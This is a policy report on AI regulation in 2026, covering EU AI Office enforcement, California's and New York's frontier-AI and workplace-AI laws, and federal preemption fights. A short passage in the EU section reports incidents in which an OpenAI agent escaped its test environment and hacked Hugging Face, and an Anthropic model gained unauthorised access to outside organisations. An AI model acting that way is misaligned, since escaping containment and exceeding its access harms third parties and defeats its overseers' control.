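The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit.

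The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, contrasts these requests with the previous year's cooperative approach. Companies whose models have systemic risk received extra questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Virkkunen did not name the companies.

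In October the Commission confirmed that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

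Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts models that a company uses only for research before release, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. But signatories to the code agree to manage systemic risks during development too. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, so the AI Office may have a stronger case under the voluntary code than under the Act.

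The questions known so far concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, which fits the four specified risks. But they may only reflect the summer's incidents, which any regulator would have asked about first. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel that the chairs had recommended, and a channel for companies that build on the models. Rights groups could use the complaint tool to ask whether a developer considered discrimination before releasing a model, and why it decided the risk wasn't systemic.

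## Catastrophic harm and workplace harm in California and New York

Legislators in California and New York handled extreme and ordinary harms in separate bills, whereas the experts who drafted the EU code put both on one list and then had to choose between them. California's SB 1047, its successor SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address disaster-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. California's unions promoted bills about software that disciplines, fires or monitors workers. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first prominent bill of each kind and signed a milder one a year later.

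### Three definitions of disaster

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and more than $100 million of computing to train. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that both houses passed, lists four kinds of "critical harm":

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
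- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions, that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime for a person
- other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The bill never specifies how many casualties count as "mass".

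SB 53, as reproduced online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with one of the same four types of weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

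New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from a weapon of the same four types or from a model committing what would be a crime with no meaningful human intervention. In 2026 legislators replaced this with SB 53's definition. The Senate's amended text adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as lost property.

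An invented case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a delivery company lets a frontier model schedule its drivers and calculate their pay, with nobody checking its work. To meet a cost target, the model falsifies the drivers' hours, and 40,000 of them lose an average of $15,000, or $600 million in total. The schedules also leave no time for rest. Three drivers die in crashes and 40 are seriously injured.

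| Text | People | Money | Does it cover the drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Probably, because of the money |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No |

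If the drivers lost $1.2 billion instead, the 2025 RAISE text would probably cover them, though the developer could blame the delivery company. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that, under RAISE, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's own activities. SB 53 expressly includes theft by false pretences, so it might cover the drivers too, but only if 40,000 sets of false pay records count as a "single incident".

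Suppose the pay was correct, but the schedules caused 2,000 serious injuries. That is more than the 50 that SB 53 requires, but careless scheduling isn't murder, assault, extortion or theft, so the law still wouldn't apply. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text also counted crimes of recklessness and gross negligence, so the state's lawyers could at least have argued that those bills applied.

Even a definition that covers the drivers mainly determines which dangers the developer has to plan for. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue the developer for damages, but SB 53 has no such remedy. Wang observed in 2024 that a model could satisfy SB 1047 and still fail the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem. Wang also noted that a model could satisfy the Blueprint and still cause a critical harm.

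### The fight over SB 1047

Extinction was part of the argument for SB 1047, but the bill's findings and definitions don't mention it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the 2023 extinction statement in its analysis and called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" against a loss of control that might end in human extinction. Wiener was much more restrained. He told reporters it was a "reasonable, light-touch bill" (Fortune, 2024) and testified at a hearing that developers of very powerful models should "evaluate for safety risks" (transcript published by CalMatters).

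The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI employees and whistleblowers Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI later sued to stop Colorado's AI act.

*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW) also wrote to Newsom in favour of the bill. NOW argued that "the AI safety standards set by California will change the world". The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents many health and public-sector workers, and the Latino Community Foundation also supported it. In a separate letter, film stars, many of them SAG-AFTRA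 members, described the bill as "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone.

Most of the AI industry, including OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then gave the bill cautious support. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", not with a developer who couldn't foresee the harm. It also objected that an early draft would have required developers to judge a model's dangers before training it. The committee quoted this objection and removed the provision.

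Academics and politicians also opposed the bill. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt academic research and open-source developers, and Nancy Pelosi and eight of California's Democrats in Congress wanted it stopped. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concluded that some of the criticism was based on possible misdescriptions of the text, and that these had influenced the final amendments.

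The legislature passed the bill anyway. The Senate had passed an early version 32 to 1, and the Assembly approved the final one 41 to 9, Fortune reported. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 over concerns that it could stifle innovation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). In his veto message, he also objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

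The EU's "high-risk" list is based on this reasoning, which should have made Newsom sympathetic to a bill about hiring and firing. But a year later he vetoed such a bill and signed SB 53, which singles out the largest models.

### Why Newsom signed SB 53

SB 53 defines harm more narrowly than Wiener's first bill in some ways and more broadly in others, so a narrower definition may not explain why it succeeded. It drops the catch-all for "other grave harms", doubles the damage figure and counts only losses from a single incident. But it adds a model that evades human control to the definition, and its findings list "loss of control" beside hacking and biological attacks. Legislators also lowered the casualty threshold as the bill advanced, from 100 people in an earlier 2025 draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

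The consequences for developers shrank much more clearly. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. Because the bill covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, those maximums would have started at about $10 million and $30 million.

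SB 53 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It has no ban, shutdown requirement or mandatory audit. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The title also changed from "Safe and Secure Innovation" to "Transparency".

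The state's expert report is another plausible explanation. After his veto, Newsom convened a working group, which Li helped lead. In June 2025 it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write those recommendations into law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given Wiener the "green light" to amend his bill the following month. It would have been awkward for Newsom to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice, especially when one of them had been a leading critic of the first bill.

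Companies had also softened their positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote, and trade groups that had simply opposed SB 1047 opposed SB 53 "unless amended". According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Companies can more easily accept a law that requires them and their competitors to do what they already do. This shift is therefore hard to separate from the weaker duties as an explanation, since companies had less to fight.

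New York offers a rough test because the RAISE Act started with a narrow definition of harm and strong duties. Its casualty threshold was the highest of the three bills, but it banned the deployment of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. If the definition were the main obstacle, Governor Kathy Hochul should have been fairly comfortable with the bill.

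Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after agreeing a rewrite with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, which objected to "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 removed the deployment ban and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also broadened the definition of catastrophic harm by lowering the casualty figure from 100 to just over 50. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and gave a state office the job of overseeing developers. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress overrides it.

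The two governors thus accepted nearly the same definition of harm once the duties attached to it were light. The definition may still have mattered, because a vague one makes any duty more frightening, and Hochul may have copied California for consistency. But weaker duties and penalties explain both outcomes, while a narrower definition explains at most one.

The industry's public arguments in New York were also mostly about burden. Opponents warned about the effect on startups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause commentary, replied that the bill would require nothing of the 9,000 companies they had in mind. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

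Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, runs a private group chat in which nine Democratic state legislators, including Wiener, compare bill language and lobbyists' claims. Bores told Axios, in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, that he and his co-sponsor had dropped a weakened section on outside audits, partly because others in the group feared it would set the upper limit for audit laws elsewhere. So the two states' laws are similar partly because their supporters coordinated and partly because companies applied pressure.

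### "No Robo Bosses"

The unions' main bill, SB 7, went through a similar process. The bill, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses" Act, would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants when they used automated decision systems, and limited how they could use the results. Newsom vetoed it in autumn 2025. According to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026), he objected to "overly broad restrictions", such as a ban on relying mainly on customer ratings, and wanted to see first how well new state privacy rules worked.

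State Senator Jerry McNerney brought the bill back in 2026 as SB 947, without the advance notices or the rules on job applicants. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the state's umbrella group for unions, supported it with examples of workers already managed by automated systems. An algorithm set the pay of nurses who find shifts through an app, and equally qualified nurses got different rates without explanation. Amazon delivery drivers could lose their work automatically for being late, even if a locked gate had delayed them. At a Senate hearing on one of the workplace bills, a Teamsters lobbyist who also spoke for transit workers, machinists, engineers and hotel workers said the use of AI tools had "gone up exponentially," according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

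Employers used the language of risk to oppose the bill. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill regulated "even low-risk applications". The April version required employers to investigate independently whenever software assisted with a decision to discipline or dismiss someone. The coalition pointed out that this would apply whether the software accounted for 1% of the decision or 99%, and that SB 7 had covered only decisions that relied "primarily" on software. Cities, counties and schools worried about cost, and Uber and Lyft argued that the bill conflicted with rules they already followed for drivers.

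The employers won on that point. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the final law bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and, when they rely primarily on software, requires a person to corroborate the decision with other information. An employer can avoid the corroboration requirement by arguing that the software was only one of several factors. Colorado's lawyers are having much the same argument over "materially influences".

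Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026 with several other workplace bills.

| Bill | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 7 | Notices to workers and applicants, and limits on automated decisions | Vetoed in 2025 |
| SB 947 | Human corroboration of automated discipline and dismissal | Signed in 2026 |
| SB 951 | Information about AI in the notices employers give before mass layoffs | Signed in 2026 |
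| AB 1883 | Limits on AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system | Signed in 2026 |
| AB 1331 | A general ban on technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Stalled in 2025, signed in 2026 |
| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals, not AI, make clinical decisions | Signed in 2026 |

Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed hardest for. Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers. Labor leaders had told him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, and he had visited South Carolina, an early primary state, that month.

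The concessions in SB 947 probably helped, but Newsom's ambitions are a good reason to doubt that the wording was decisive. He gave two objections to SB 7, its breadth and the new privacy rules. SB 947, the 2026 bill, was narrower, but the privacy rules had been final for only a year, so he had little time to judge them before changing his mind.

### Whose cause the frontier bills were

Some unions supported SB 1047, but labour as a whole didn't make it a priority. The California Labor Federation (2024), as the umbrella group was then called, listed the bills it wanted most in the final votes that August. They included bills to require human operators in driverless trucks, limit AI in call centres for public benefits, and give actors control over digital copies of themselves. SB 1047 wasn't on the list, though SAG-AFTRA and SEIU, the two big unions that backed it, had each co-sponsored a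 bill that was on it.

The timing makes it unlikely that the actors were simply trading support with SB 1047's sponsors. Newsom had already signed two bills on digital replicas when the film stars wrote to him, and they thanked him for it in the same letter, so they no longer needed the sponsors' help on those bills. They may have hoped for help later, but nothing in their published words suggests a bargain. They said they supported SB 1047 because it protected everybody, which means they were acting more as citizens than as a union defending its members.

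There's even less sign of unions leading the later bills. SB 53's sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The Labor Federation and the Teamsters sponsored SB 947. No group sponsored both bills, but sponsoring a bill takes much more work than endorsing one, so this doesn't rule out quieter support by either bill's sponsors for the other.

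One clause in the frontier bills resembled labour law. SB 1047 protected employees, contractors and even unpaid advisers who reported dangers to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner. This would have been a natural cause for unions. SB 53 kept protections for employees but dropped those for contractors, and New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

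The two camps' language has since become more alike. Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), celebrated the new laws and spoke of ensuring "human control over this technology" and of "controlling this technology, not being controlled by it". A researcher worried about extinction could have written either phrase, but the overlap is as slight as in Burnham's call for human control, since SB 947 does not address a model that escapes its developer.

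Unions also needed little help in Sacramento from the groups behind SB 53. A union federation can offer a governor with national ambitions an endorsement and volunteers, which matter a great deal in a Democratic primary. Those groups had much less to offer him, and relied on an expert report and duties that the largest companies could accept.

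## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could override all the state laws that unions and safety campaigners won in California, New York and Colorado. This is called preemption, when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. AI companies and the Trump administration have wanted it since 2025. Their first attempt was so broad that it united labour, civil society, the catastrophic-risk community and many Republicans against them. Later proposals each exempt the laws that some of these groups support and override the laws that others support, which gives part of the alliance a reason to leave.

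### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI, including laws already in force. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have suspended rules on software that ranks job applicants and on chatbots and frontier models. The clause exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and it set no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill by a single vote.

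State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Unions and safety groups also opposed it, and each group had a different objection. Seventeen Republican governors complained that Congress was taking power from the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, defended her state's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices. Children's advocates raised concerns about chatbots, and the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, about jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill without noticing the moratorium, objected that it violated states' rights and that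 nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

This was an incompletely theorised agreement of the easiest kind, because the opponents only had to agree to delete a paragraph. Deleting it let everyone keep their own state law, so nobody had to decide whether a cloned voice was worse than a bioweapon or which an agency should address first.

Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, then agreed with Blackburn on a five-year version that exempted state laws on her main concerns, child safety and people's voices and likenesses. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics pointed out that companies could use that phrase to challenge nearly any law. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment.

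Preemption was less unpopular than the 99–1 vote suggests, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed. A vote on the five-year version might have been close if Blackburn had still supported it. The opponents were united partly because the exemption was badly drafted, and later proposals had better ones.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and failed again. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans had pushed for a compromise that would let states keep protecting children and preventing fraud.

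The same article lists the priorities of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had fought the measure. Protecting children came first, then crime and national security, and finally "long-term frontier-model risks". ARI is one of the main groups lobbying for safety rules on frontier models, so the order may reflect what Republican legislators were willing to listen to.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, the president of the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right, but a president can still make a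 state law expensive to defend. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026 after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the act.

The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a role. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, under which a law like Colorado's original act would be void where it conflicted with federal rules. The proposal relies on the order's theory that a state law against discriminatory results can force a model to give untrue answers, which deceive consumers. This theory treats the civil rights groups' remedy as the harm. EPIC told the commission that it had no power to preempt state law. By then, Colorado had already repealed the act.

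The White House also asked Congress for a statute in its March 2026 framework, which proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" but would have let states keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection, fraud, local zoning and their own purchases of AI, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Ten months earlier, the House had passed a moratorium that had no special provision for children. EPIC still dismissed the framework as "light on protection", partly because it would have required so little of AI companies.

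### Which harms each proposal leaves to the states

The proposals differ mainly in which state laws they would override.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI, for ten years | General laws that treat AI like other technology |
| Blackburn's outline, December 2025 | Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and most laws on digital replicas of people | General laws |
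| White House framework, March 2026 | Most AI laws | General laws, and laws on children, consumers, fraud, zoning and state purchases |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on the use or deployment of AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws, and laws on use, children and state purchases |
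| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Not yet public |

Sponsors of federal preemption most consistently want to override state laws on catastrophic risk. This is the easiest kind of AI regulation to defend as a federal matter, because only a few companies train frontier models and they sell them everywhere. It is also the kind that the fewest voters care about. Legislators who override a child-safety law have to answer to parents, whereas SB 53, California's frontier AI law, mostly matters to a handful of companies and to campaigners who worry about extreme risks.

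### Blackburn's bill

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's bill, outlined in her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, would require large developers to write plans for managing catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, it would override state laws on catastrophic risk. The outline lists no override of state laws protecting children, and the bill would add federal protections that states could help enforce. In The Daily Signal's *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*, Blackburn called the bill's beneficiaries "the four Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities.

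That slogan is more like the EU's list of high-risk uses than a vague word such as "safety", because each C has its own clauses. A songwriter can support one set without caring about the set on conservatives. Catastrophic risk isn't one of the four Cs, but the outline covers it in some detail and would ban developers from releasing an advanced system before they comply with a federal testing programme that examines loss of control.

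Blackburn's full *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), released in March, changed several of these terms. It drops the separate section on catastrophic-risk plans but keeps the testing programme. It also replaces the outline's "Federal AI Safety Institute" with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's preferred name. Its general preemption clause preserves "any generally applicable law", and its liability provisions would override a state law only where that law conflicts with them.

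The draft bill could help labour by requiring companies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, or decided not to hire, because of AI. Failing to report could cost up to $1 million per violation, and anyone, including a union, could sue to enforce the requirement. Artists would gain a federal right over their voice and likeness, and using copyrighted work to train AI would no longer count as fair use. The AI industry would get little of the relief it wanted from preemption, because the bill would let people sue developers over defective products.

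Civil rights groups would lose the most. The draft requires annual outside audits of "high-risk" AI, a category that covers education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure, much as the EU's does. In the outline, the audits were meant to detect discrimination based on protected characteristics "including political affiliation". Under the March text, auditors would look only for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. A hiring tool that rejected Black applicants could pass if it treated Republicans and Democrats alike. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, includes an endorsement that praises the bill for resisting "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates", so at least one supporter saw its opposition to such rules as an advantage.

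Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft in the months after its release, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

The most serious attempt at a compromise came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft adopted roughly California's definition of catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI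 Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would also require audits of the largest laboratories twice a year, which neither California's nor New York's law does.

The bill would therefore have given the catastrophic-risk community stronger rules than any state had, but kept it from asking states for more. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which matters to artists trying to find out whether a company used their work.

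The Great American AI Act's distinction between developing and using AI was meant to leave some state protections in place. State laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would have survived, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. On a plain reading, California's new rules on automated dismissal would have survived too. Companies would also have had to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

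But the line is not always clear. Suppose a state requires the maker of a CV-screening tool to test it for racial bias before selling it. The law exists because of how employers use the tool, but the duty falls on the developer during development. A company could reasonably argue that Congress had suspended the law.

Union leaders Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants jointly gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a "giveaway to the AI industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). They objected to blocking "responsible state laws" in general, although the laws unions had won most recently regulate employers' use of AI and probably weren't at risk. This suggests that they distrusted the companies or the drafting.

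J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, was more concerned about enforcement, warning that without federal staff the bill was "just words on paper". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Her claim is overstated, because the draft exempted laws on AI use from preemption and added audits that no state had.

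The safety groups had the most to gain, but they also opposed preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control and supported the audits. But Steinhauser opposed overriding state laws, pointing out that they did far more on child safety and consumer protection.

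An organisation that cared only about catastrophe might have accepted the exchange. These groups may have turned it down out of loyalty to their allies, or because they expected states to pass stronger frontier laws within the three years. Both explanations fit their public statements, but only the second would give them a reason to refuse if the exchange affected no one else.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, also objected, saying the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" put trade secrets at risk. On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, so the sponsors faced opposition from every group whose support they needed.

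The bill they introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, with more duties for bigger spenders. The middle tier must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must also give a federally licensed verifier continuous access to their records. If the verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model. A final suspension lasts 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding, and a company that defies it faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

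For campaigners on catastrophic risk, this is far stronger than SB 53, which requires no audit and gives no power to stop a model. But they should worry about one definition, which has the verifier judge whether the developer has reduced risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that plausibly claims its model will cure diseases could justify a larger chance of disaster than one selling a slightly better chatbot.

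The July preemption clause lists the subjects it covers instead of relying on the word "development". It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the summary, it targets SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so "new" apparently doesn't protect laws already passed. The clause explicitly exempts laws protecting minors. The June freeze would have ended after three years, but the summary of the July clause gives no expiry date.

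Most of labour's gains disappeared with the rest of the longer draft. The July summary does not mention layoffs, and ARI complained in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. ARI was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of its concerns, but it still opposed the preemption clause.

### The Senate negotiations

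In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on the bill, which was based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

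The senators had not published the bill's text, so it was unclear which state laws it would override. If it overrode only laws on catastrophic risk, it would resemble the FRONTIER Act with a stronger power to stop a release. If it overrode state AI laws in general, unions and children's groups could lose everything they defended in 2025 and get nothing in return on the issues they care about. Cruz described the bill's subject as biological or nuclear threats, which leaves out the loss of control that safety campaigners also worry about. The senators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

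Three of the laws and bills include a "duty of care," each aimed at a different harm. Colorado's 2024 act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, Blackburn's draft would require it to protect chatbot users, and the Senate version would require it to prevent catastrophe. Lawyers know what the phrase means, and readers can see which harm each text covers, so it doesn't blur the disagreement as "safety" does.

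Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation. This is a small example of the competition for officials' time described by the distraction claim, but here a present harm displaced catastrophic risk.

### The case for one national standard

The best argument for preemption is that a company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so the strictest state effectively sets the rules for people who can't vote there. Different state rules can also raise costs without adding much protection. California and New York, for instance, set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and a developer has to track both.

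Supporters also argue that a federal law would be better than the government acting without one. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised an episode earlier in 2026 in which officials, apparently caught by surprise, relied on powers never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. It saw the Great American AI Act as a chance to provide clear authority, which companies have as much reason to want as safety campaigners do.

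Preemption is also what Republicans get in exchange for regulation. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom and favours a federal standard, argues that overriding state laws will require a bipartisan compromise. Without preemption, Obernolte probably couldn't persuade many Republicans to vote for compulsory audits. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

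The Obernolte–Trahan bills would mainly override state laws on frontier AI, which are already similar. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's definition of catastrophic risk, and both laws put their main duties on very large companies that can afford compliance staff. State rules on hiring, chatbots, deepfakes and health care vary more and affect many more businesses. The bills mostly leave those rules alone, because the push to override them brought the 2025 alliance together. The supporters' best reply is that preemption would stop frontier laws from diverging later, which is a reasonable goal but less urgent than they suggest.

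### Super PACs and the Bores race

While Congress argued over wording, AI investors and companies spent heavily on elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. The largest on the industry side, Leading the Future, started in 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

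Its main target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. By mid-June 2026, the group had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Political groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. This brought the total spent or pledged on the primary to more than $21 million.

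A researcher quoted by Brown and colleagues described the divide as being for or against regulation. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. If that is sincere, the two sides disagree about whether the federal government or the states should act, which is the preemption fight. Sceptics can reasonably answer that Congress had passed no such regulation, so insisting on federal action meant no rules for the time being.

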